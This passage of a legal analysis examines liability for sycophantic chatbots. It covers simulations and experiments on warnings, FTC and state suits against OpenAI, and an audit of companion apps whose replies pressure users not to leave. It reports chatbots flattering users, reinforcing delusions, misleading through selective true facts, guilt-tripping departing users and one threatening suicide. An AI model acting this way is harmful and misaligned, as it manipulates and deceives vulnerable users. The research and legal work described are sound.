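The user is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, the chatbot reports whatever evidence, real or invented, will most strengthen the opinion she just stated. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100 percent and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They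 counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

In the main simulations, each piece of evidence points to the truth 60 percent of the time, so a user who trusts the chatbot changes her odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 with every reply. If she starts undecided, she becomes more than 99 percent confident in the false answer once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Sycophancy makes this more likely because once she leans toward the false answer, she states it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic.

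Chandra and colleagues then gave the user the equivalent of a warning: she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. Spirals became much less common, but they still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. The chatbot was honest often enough to be worth believing, so the flattery still influenced her. From 60 percent upward, spirals became rarer because she noticed the pattern and grew skeptical. An earlier study they cite estimated that roughly 50 to 70 percent of real chatbots' replies were sycophantic, which is close to the point where awareness starts to work better.

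Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem either. It could still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, and an informed user found this harder to detect than made-up facts.

A warning can matter in court even if it does not always work. If it prevents more than half of the injuries, it would probably have protected a victim picked at random. The large reduction in the simulation therefore gives some support to a plaintiff such as Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. However, Brooks kept spiraling even after he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, and real people are less rational than the simulated user. The model is also about false beliefs, so it has little bearing on the case of Adam Raine, whose parents do not claim that ChatGPT convinced him of a fact.

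Experiments with real people are less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 adults discuss a personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warned that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could damage relationships and well-being. These slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

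The results are consistent with a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be meaningful, and for some outcomes their margin of error includes slightly larger effects. Each participant also had only one short conversation about an everyday dispute, so the experiment cannot rule out that a warning would help over months of use. Still, it gives little reason to expect much from a banner.

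More specific warnings may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and how it would try, reduced its persuasive effect. But people may more easily resist a chatbot that argues with them than one that agrees with them.

A warning could also keep people away from the product. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the stronger labels made participants slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Charbel Habib said that if his son had known of a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it," The San Francisco Focal reported. A jury may discount such testimony because it is easy to give after a death. In Adam's case, a warning to parents is more plausible. He had started by using ChatGPT for homework, and a clear notice that long conversations could weaken the safeguards might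 have led his parents to look at what he was doing. OpenAI would answer that nobody knows whether they would have read it or whether he would have stopped.

### If a warning would not have helped

If jurors decide that no warning would have changed the outcome, the failure-to-warn claim fails, regardless of what OpenAI knew. The design claim can survive, and in some ways it gets stronger, because a company that argues that warnings cannot protect a suicidal teenager is close to admitting that only a differently designed chatbot could. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing how models behave, such as by having them ask questions or offer other perspectives before they validate the user.

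The Raines say OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations, and they point to the copyright refusals as proof. They also cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately telling the user that it is not human and referring them to a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI could reply that abruptly ending a conversation may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to weigh that danger against the one Adam faced. The family would still have to prove that the design caused his death, and the hundred referrals would also help OpenAI on that question.

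Under a strict liability design claim, the flags and the rule changes would matter mostly for punitive damages. But if Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the family will have to rely on negligence, and the case will again center on what OpenAI knew or should have known about its users, and about Adam.

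## Consumer protection enforcement against OpenAI by the states and the FTC

A government that sues a chatbot maker can challenge the practice itself, as New Mexico did with Meta, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proving that anyone there knew it was harmful. By the end of October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, and the FTC was investigating the company.

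### The federal test for an unfair practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), added in 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

None of these conditions concerns the company's state of mind. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against a company whose website let people create checks but did not properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts. The company blamed the fraudsters who used the site. The court answered that the law requires neither deceit nor "actual knowledge of the harm." But it did ask whether the injury was a predictable consequence of what the company had done, so a company could still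 defend itself to some extent by showing that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### Is flattery unfair?

The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness treats financial loss and risks to health or safety as substantial injury, but says emotional harm is ordinarily not enough. A chatbot maker would argue that loneliness, dependence and bad advice about a quarrel are emotional harms. It would also argue that the suicides and psychotic episodes are rare among hundreds of millions of users, and that nobody has shown flattery caused them.

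The argument that harm is rare is the weaker half of that defense. In 1984 the FTC ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn adequately that its tractors could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the fuel cap, although it rejected a charge of deception. About a dozen serious accidents had occurred among some 1.3 million tractors, but the FTC found the injury substantial because the burns were so severe. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT worsened the condition of even one in a thousand of them, that would be 560 people. That rate is hypothetical, and the government would need evidence to support one like it.

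For a practice to be unfair, consumers must not be able to reasonably avoid the harm. A company can point out that anyone can close the app, and that users noticed the flattery of April 2025 almost at once and complained. That is a poor answer for users who believed the praise, because people cannot avoid an influence they have not recognized. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, even explicit warnings did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's effect. The FTC's policy statement also mentions sellers who exercise undue influence over highly susceptible people, which comes close to describing a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. Children are the clearest case of users who cannot reasonably avoid the harm.

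*Not outweighed by benefits.* OpenAI would want to count every benefit ChatGPT provides to its users. The government would say that the challenged practice is the flattery, so only the benefits of flattery count, and a less sycophantic chatbot could still help with homework. I think the government has the better argument, since the statute refers to an "act or practice" and not a product. But flattery has benefits too. Users preferred the April update in testing, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their objections could be evidence of a benefit or of dependence.

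The case for unfairness is therefore strongest where a chatbot reinforces a delusion or encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and weak where it overpraises a business plan. An FTC order aimed at the first kind of conversation would be easier to defend than a general ban on flattery.

### Where knowledge comes back in

Knowledge matters again once the government wants money, or wants to hold an executive responsible.

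| Remedy | What the government must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|
| FTC order to stop an unfair practice | Nothing |
| Civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule | Actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied" from objective circumstances, that the act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |
| Civil penalty for a practice the FTC condemned in an earlier litigated order, even one against another company | Actual knowledge that the practice was unfair or deceptive and unlawful |
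| Refunds after an FTC order, where no rule applies | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Order against an executive | Nothing, if the executive took part or had authority to control the practice |
| Money from an executive for a company's deception | Knowledge of the deception, reckless indifference to the truth, or deliberate avoidance of it |

A penalty depends partly on the company's knowledge of the law, so a company that knew its chatbot was hurting people might still escape one if it had no reason to think that a rule applied. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation at 2025 rates.

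No FTC rule covers sycophancy, so a first federal case over it would probably end in an order without a penalty, although violating the order later would carry one. The FTC used to ask federal courts directly for refunds, but the U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). To get money from a chatbot maker quickly, the agency would need to find a violation of an existing rule or law, such as its rule on children's data or the law on online subscriptions, which it used against Amazon.

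### What Amazon's managers wrote

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership program, alleging that checkout pages enrolled people who had not meant to join and that Amazon deliberately made cancelling hard. Customers could join with one or two clicks, but to cancel online they had to get through four pages with fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

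The FTC brought an unfairness claim and relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. The law treats a violation of that act like a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties if it proved the defendant acted knowingly.

Amazon's internal messages supplied much of the evidence. When the FTC announced the settlement, it quoted staff who had called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer." Its complaint alleged that Prime's leaders had slowed, rejected or reversed design changes that would have reduced accidental enrollment, because the changes would also have reduced revenue. Such remarks prove little by themselves, since employees exaggerate. But when employees describe the harm in writing and managers decide to keep the design, it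 is very hard for the company to argue that nobody knew about the harm.

In September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the subscription law by taking billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms. He also held that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved at trial. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided what its managers had known. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

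The public evidence about OpenAI's April 2025 update resembles the Amazon evidence in one respect, because staff objected to a design that did well on a business measure. But an unwanted subscription is itself a harm, and Amazon's staff described it as one, while OpenAI's testers reportedly said that the model felt off and too eager. In a comparable exchange at OpenAI, someone would have written that users were becoming dependent or delusional, and a manager would have replied that the return rate was too good to give up, but nobody has published such an exchange.

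### The FTC's questions to chatbot makers

On September 11, 2025, two weeks before the Amazon settlement, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

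A company will find it hard to answer those questions without revealing what it knows. If it measured harm, it has to describe what it measured. A company that reports detailed tests of engagement but none of dependence has documented the same gap that hurt the asbestos manufacturers.

The 2026 investigation is more adversarial. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Testimony can establish who read a warning, which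 is often unclear from documents. The FTC has not accused either company of a violation, and the reported subjects of the investigation are much broader than flattery.

### Florida's complaint

States have sued chatbot companies without waiting for the FTC. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally.

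The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida pleads the three conditions of the federal test, but it also relies on an older state definition that covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers." The older definition lets a judge more easily condemn conduct because it seems wrong.

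Florida's penalty is also easier to win than a federal one. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Proof that the company should have known is therefore enough for a penalty in Florida, though it cannot support punitive damages in California. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty on a single count would be $200 million.

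#### Engagement and sycophancy

Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking whether or not what it tells them is true, because longer use brings in training data and subscriptions and raises the company's value. The state describes sycophancy as a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025.

The complaint has better evidence that ChatGPT flattered users than it has of OpenAI's purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the chat logs of Allan Brooks, the man who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told Brooks that he would need the paid version to develop his theory, and he upgraded immediately. His payment is a small financial injury that directly benefited OpenAI, which helps a state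 that has to prove an unfair practice. But it does not show that anyone trained ChatGPT to sell subscriptions to deluded people.

Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio means little without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

Florida's complaint does not mention the April 2025 A/B test, the return rate or the testers' objections, which are the best public evidence about OpenAI's motives. It also calls sycophancy a planned feature, a claim OpenAI can easily answer because its own rules prohibited sycophancy and it withdrew the worst version within days. Florida would have a stronger case if it alleged that OpenAI rewarded approval and return visits, was told how the resulting model behaved, and released it anyway.

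#### Staff warnings

The complaint devotes many pages to warnings from inside OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, told the board that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else." OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team allegedly received 1 or 2 percent before OpenAI dissolved it. One employee said the company planned the launch party for GPT-4o "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

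If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's leaders tended to put safety second, which supports the negligence counts. The accounts are much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew flattery was injuring people, because Leike's team worried about AI that might escape human control, and nobody in these passages mentions dependence or delusion. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, its announcement of the case, Florida accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings." Most of the episodes in the complaint are better described as ignoring or overruling warnings.

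A 2023 OpenAI report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the model, given unsafe input, might produce harmful content such as "advice on committing crimes." Florida correctly treats this as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. But because OpenAI published the report, it is hard to use as evidence that the company concealed the danger. The state would have to argue that a technical paper does not inform parents who see only the advertisements.

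#### Safety claims

To show deception, Florida has to identify statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." A judge may well find the first too vague to be false, but the second is a testable factual claim about how the product works for teens.

The complaint also challenges advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. This part of the case seems weaker to me because the chat window displays a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and few people would take an advertisement about a farm as a promise of accuracy. But the warning doesn't cover flattery or dependence, so it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI hid those risks.

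#### Children's data and Altman's liability

One count draws on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. For a service aimed at a general audience, that law applies only when the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Florida infers OpenAI's knowledge partly from "widespread reporting" that children use ChatGPT, but news reports show only what OpenAI should have known. Actual knowledge would require more direct evidence, such as an internal estimate of how many users are under 13 or an account whose owner had told ChatGPT she was under 13.

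Florida's act permits liability for officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter. The complaint alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release, but gives no source for this. Its claim that he overruled safety staff before GPT-4o is more specific. It also alleges that he told the board at a 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when the panel had not approved all of them. That would be serious, but it would have misled directors, not consumers. To connect Altman with consumer deception, Florida needs to show that he made or approved a public safety claim while knowing facts that contradicted it.

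Apart from OpenAI's public statements, Florida pleads its facts on information and belief, and it takes many of them from journalism. Its case on OpenAI's knowledge will depend on what it obtains in discovery.

### The eight suits of October 14

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

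The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states say it maintained an appearance of caution through its nonprofit status, its unfulfilled promise to provide computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. They cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims about sycophancy and imitated emotion to those against social media companies, because the states present both traits as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence.

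A chatbot that imitates emotion is easier to attack as deceptive than a feed of videos. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes the theory that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. On that account, the harm comes from combining flattery with bad advice, because flattery would do little damage if the medical advice were sound, and fewer people would be persuaded by a blunt chatbot.

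The complaints differ in emphasis and in the laws they use:

- Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Discouraging a child from talking to a parent would also make the harm harder to avoid.
- Idaho accuses OpenAI of "reckless behavior," in a passage quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Recklessness requires more than the constructive knowledge on which Florida can rely.
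- Iowa accuses the company of failing to warn about ChatGPT or restrict its use, particularly by minors. It also has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.
- Nebraska is suing under two general consumer protection statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, as KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reported. The design law gives it a claim that is less dependent on what OpenAI told the public.

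At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent remark by Altman that the world ought to "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports her reply that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that." The remark helps the states politically, but it is modest evidence. It shows that Altman expects some harm, as the maker of almost any widely used product must, which falls short of conscious disregard. The federal unfairness test also involves weighing benefits against harm, though a court does this rather than the company.

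### Letters that put OpenAI on notice

The states can also point to their own warnings. On August 25, 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and eleven other companies, mainly about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In a second bipartisan letter in December, attorneys general demanded better safeguards and cited numerous incidents of harm to vulnerable people, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). They complained specifically of sycophantic and delusional outputs.

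Once OpenAI had received the second letter from prosecutors, it could hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate whether flattery was hurting people, even though the letter did not prove its accusations. In states that penalize companies for what they should have known, this makes OpenAI's conduct after December 2025 easier to punish than its release of GPT-4o in 2024.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the cases

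OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding to them. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. It also wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company."

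The average is a reasonable answer to the claim that ChatGPT has addicted teenagers in general, but it is weak evidence about the few who are in danger. OpenAI's own researchers warned in 2025 that effects on a small group can be missed in averages across the platform. Adam Raine allegedly used ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day shortly before he died. OpenAI could answer the states better by publishing the share of teenagers who use ChatGPT for more than, say, two hours a day, and how that share has changed.

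The new teen version also has an uncertain effect on liability. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the eight complaints may predate it, so OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem and that a court order is unnecessary. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. Even if OpenAI has fixed the problem, it could still face penalties for earlier conduct.

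The October coalition has only eight members, seven of them Republicans, while 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. A separate, broader investigation may matter more. Miller (2026) reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that OpenAI confirmed in June it was working with the states. New York and California are leading the investigation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*, and New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, as well as the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. Those documents could show how much weight OpenAI gave the return rate in April 2025, which Florida's complaint leaves out.

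As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether OpenAI violated any of the nine states' laws, and the FTC had not sued the company over ChatGPT.

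## Companion apps that resist goodbyes: the experiments, and laws that look at effects

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and some of those chatbots object when a user tries to leave. A company accused of flattering its users can answer that they liked the flattery, as OpenAI's test users did in April 2025, but it is harder to claim that users like being pressed to stay after they have said goodbye. Some laws also allow action against such a design because of its effects, with little or no proof of what the company knew.

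### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

Julian De Freitas, who directs the Ethical Intelligence Lab at Harvard Business School, found that companion apps can make people less lonely, then looked for ways an app might encourage an unhealthy attachment. He chose to study goodbyes because they are a clear sign that the user wants to leave, according to Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026).

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) and two colleagues collected 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers then classified the replies and counted only those they classified the same way.

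In 37.4 percent of their replies, five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a mental wellness app, never did it, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31 percent. Both overall rates count each app equally, however many people use it, so they don't measure how often real users get such a reply.

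De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated." A company could quote him to argue that nobody had reason to foresee the problem, but companies could have run the same check on their own products, since it took only 200 short chats per app.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, concludes from Flourish's clean record that such manipulation is a design choice. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, which helps a plaintiff who has to point to a safer design. But its record does not show that anyone at the other companies chose the manipulation. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the behavior came from training or from developers' instructions, and whether the designers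 knew how common it was.

### What the replies did to people

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, from an imaginary app and rated their reactions.

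| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time after the goodbye | Average messages after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: hints at one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
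| Pressure to respond: demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit: says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, apparently because some replies fit more than one tactic.

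Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. In the study's best-known result, people sent 14 times more messages after the hint of one more thing than after a polite farewell. But the polite farewell drew only about one message for every four people, so even a small increase looks large as a ratio. On average, people who got the hint sent Jessie between three and four more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

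Curiosity explained the extra use when Jessie hinted at something more. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every group but none of the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor people's ratings of enjoyment explained the extra use in any group. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

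Many measures of engagement would count those messages as a success. One participant replied to Jessie, "You can't stop me," and the ten-minute signal that Meta's character team tried would have counted that reply in Jessie's favor.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it did not need an established bond. In his 2026 summary, De Freitas adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting when they saw an intent to manipulate them. But they often don't see it. Restraint and emotional neglect made people want to quit the app, warn others and hold the company liable, while the hint had no measurable effect on any of these. A company that watched only complaints and cancellations would therefore miss the tactic that worked best. Jurors might miss it too, which matters under California's consumer expectations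 test.

The participants in these experiments were paid adults talking once to a chatbot they had just met, and nobody measured lost sleep, dependence or clinical harm. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore its pleading.

### Newer evidence from longer relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything." Another told a Character.AI character that she wanted to break up, and it threatened to kill itself. The threat made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

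Another participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a company profiting directly from a user's attachment, but it is one person's account and does not show that anyone designed the arguments to sell messages. Responsibility for the suicide threat is also complicated because another user created the character that made it, basing it on a figure in a book who had a mental illness.

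The study had sixteen volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It also did not repeat the Harvard experiments. There is also evidence against treating companions as inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

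### Acting against a stated wish

A plea to stay is stronger evidence of exploitation than a generally agreeable tone because the user has just said they want to leave. Longer use after a goodbye no longer suggests that the product is giving people what they want, so Mark Zuckerberg's defense of Instagram, that people come back because they value it, does not work here. The experiments support this, since the extra minutes brought no extra enjoyment.

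The benefits of this design are also easier to weigh. Removing the plea to stay changes only one message, while removing flattery changes every conversation, and a user who leaves can always come back. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its customers lose much without the plea.

The evidence still varies by tactic. The most common replies in the audit were ones a friendly host might make, such as "You're leaving already?" Some users also want a jealous or lovesick character and would find a brisk farewell out of place. If a user saying goodbye may be suicidal, there is good reason to keep them talking. The argument that a companion exploits its users is strongest when it invents a need or withholds something to keep a user who has clearly finished, and the company gains from the extra use.

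Even then, the reply doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew what the product did. The definition of exploitation used here requires that the company at least had reason to know. Since the study named five apps in 2025, their makers have had a specific reason to check.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

That question matters less under European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament and EU governments added the words about effect to the Commission's original proposal, so the ban can apply even if nobody meant to change what users do. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the article, but they are not binding,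 and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means, according to the European Commission's announcement (2025).

Among other things, a regulator would have to show that a company put the companion app on the market, put it into service or used it. That is easy for a released app, and the guidelines also cover general-purpose chatbots. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act does not cover research and testing before release, so a developer may study manipulative replies in the laboratory. An A/B test on customers of an app already on sale would be much harder to fit within that exemption.

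The system must also use techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The word "purposefully" seems to make intent matter again, but Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission includes techniques that "objectively aim" to influence behavior. A regulator could therefore infer the purpose from the technique. A reply that withholds something to stop a user leaving arguably fits that description, whether a person or a model wrote it. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. A company might say that its model picked up clinginess from romantic fiction, but it would still need to show that it had taken those steps, which would be difficult if it had never tested how the model responds to goodbyes.

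Next, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The Harvard experiments are good evidence that the replies cause people to stay, but less clear evidence that they impair decisions in this way. Most of the people who kept typing said again that they were leaving, so Jessie had delayed them without changing their minds. The hint of one more thing fits the condition better, because in every continued conversation the researchers read from that group, the person had become curious.

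The hardest condition to meet is significant harm, which the altered behavior must cause or be reasonably likely to cause. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates and whether it can be reversed. A delay of 82 seconds is not significant harm, and even five a day would add up to less than seven minutes. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as a teenager who stays up most of the night because her companion says it cannot bear to be alone. The regulator would also have to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behavior, and from that behavior to the harm.

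### Age, disability and loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also covers systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort behavior, and it has the same requirement of significant harm. But the regulator does not have to prove a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. One example in the guidelines, a system that uses unpredictable rewards and "dopamine-like loops" to encourage compulsive use, resembles engagement optimization aimed at children.

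Loneliness is not on the list. The provision protects a lonely teenager because of her age, and it might protect someone with severe, lasting depression if that counts as a disability. A lonely but healthy adult, probably a typical customer of these apps, would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act, authorities setting the fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so what the company knew can affect the amount.

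### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it leaves out customer service bots and some video game characters. Its main duties are specific:

- If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must say clearly that it is not.
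- The company may not run the chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services.
- For users the company knows are minors, it must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027, the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including on how often it referred users to crisis services.

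Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They do not have to show that the company knew its chatbot was dangerous. But the duties to minors depend on the company knowing the user's age, so a company that never asks has an obvious defense.

SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from pleading with a user to stay or hinting at one more thing. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and to avoid encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. Of the replies described here, the law most plausibly covers the character's threat of suicide, because the character's maker must have a protocol to prevent such content.

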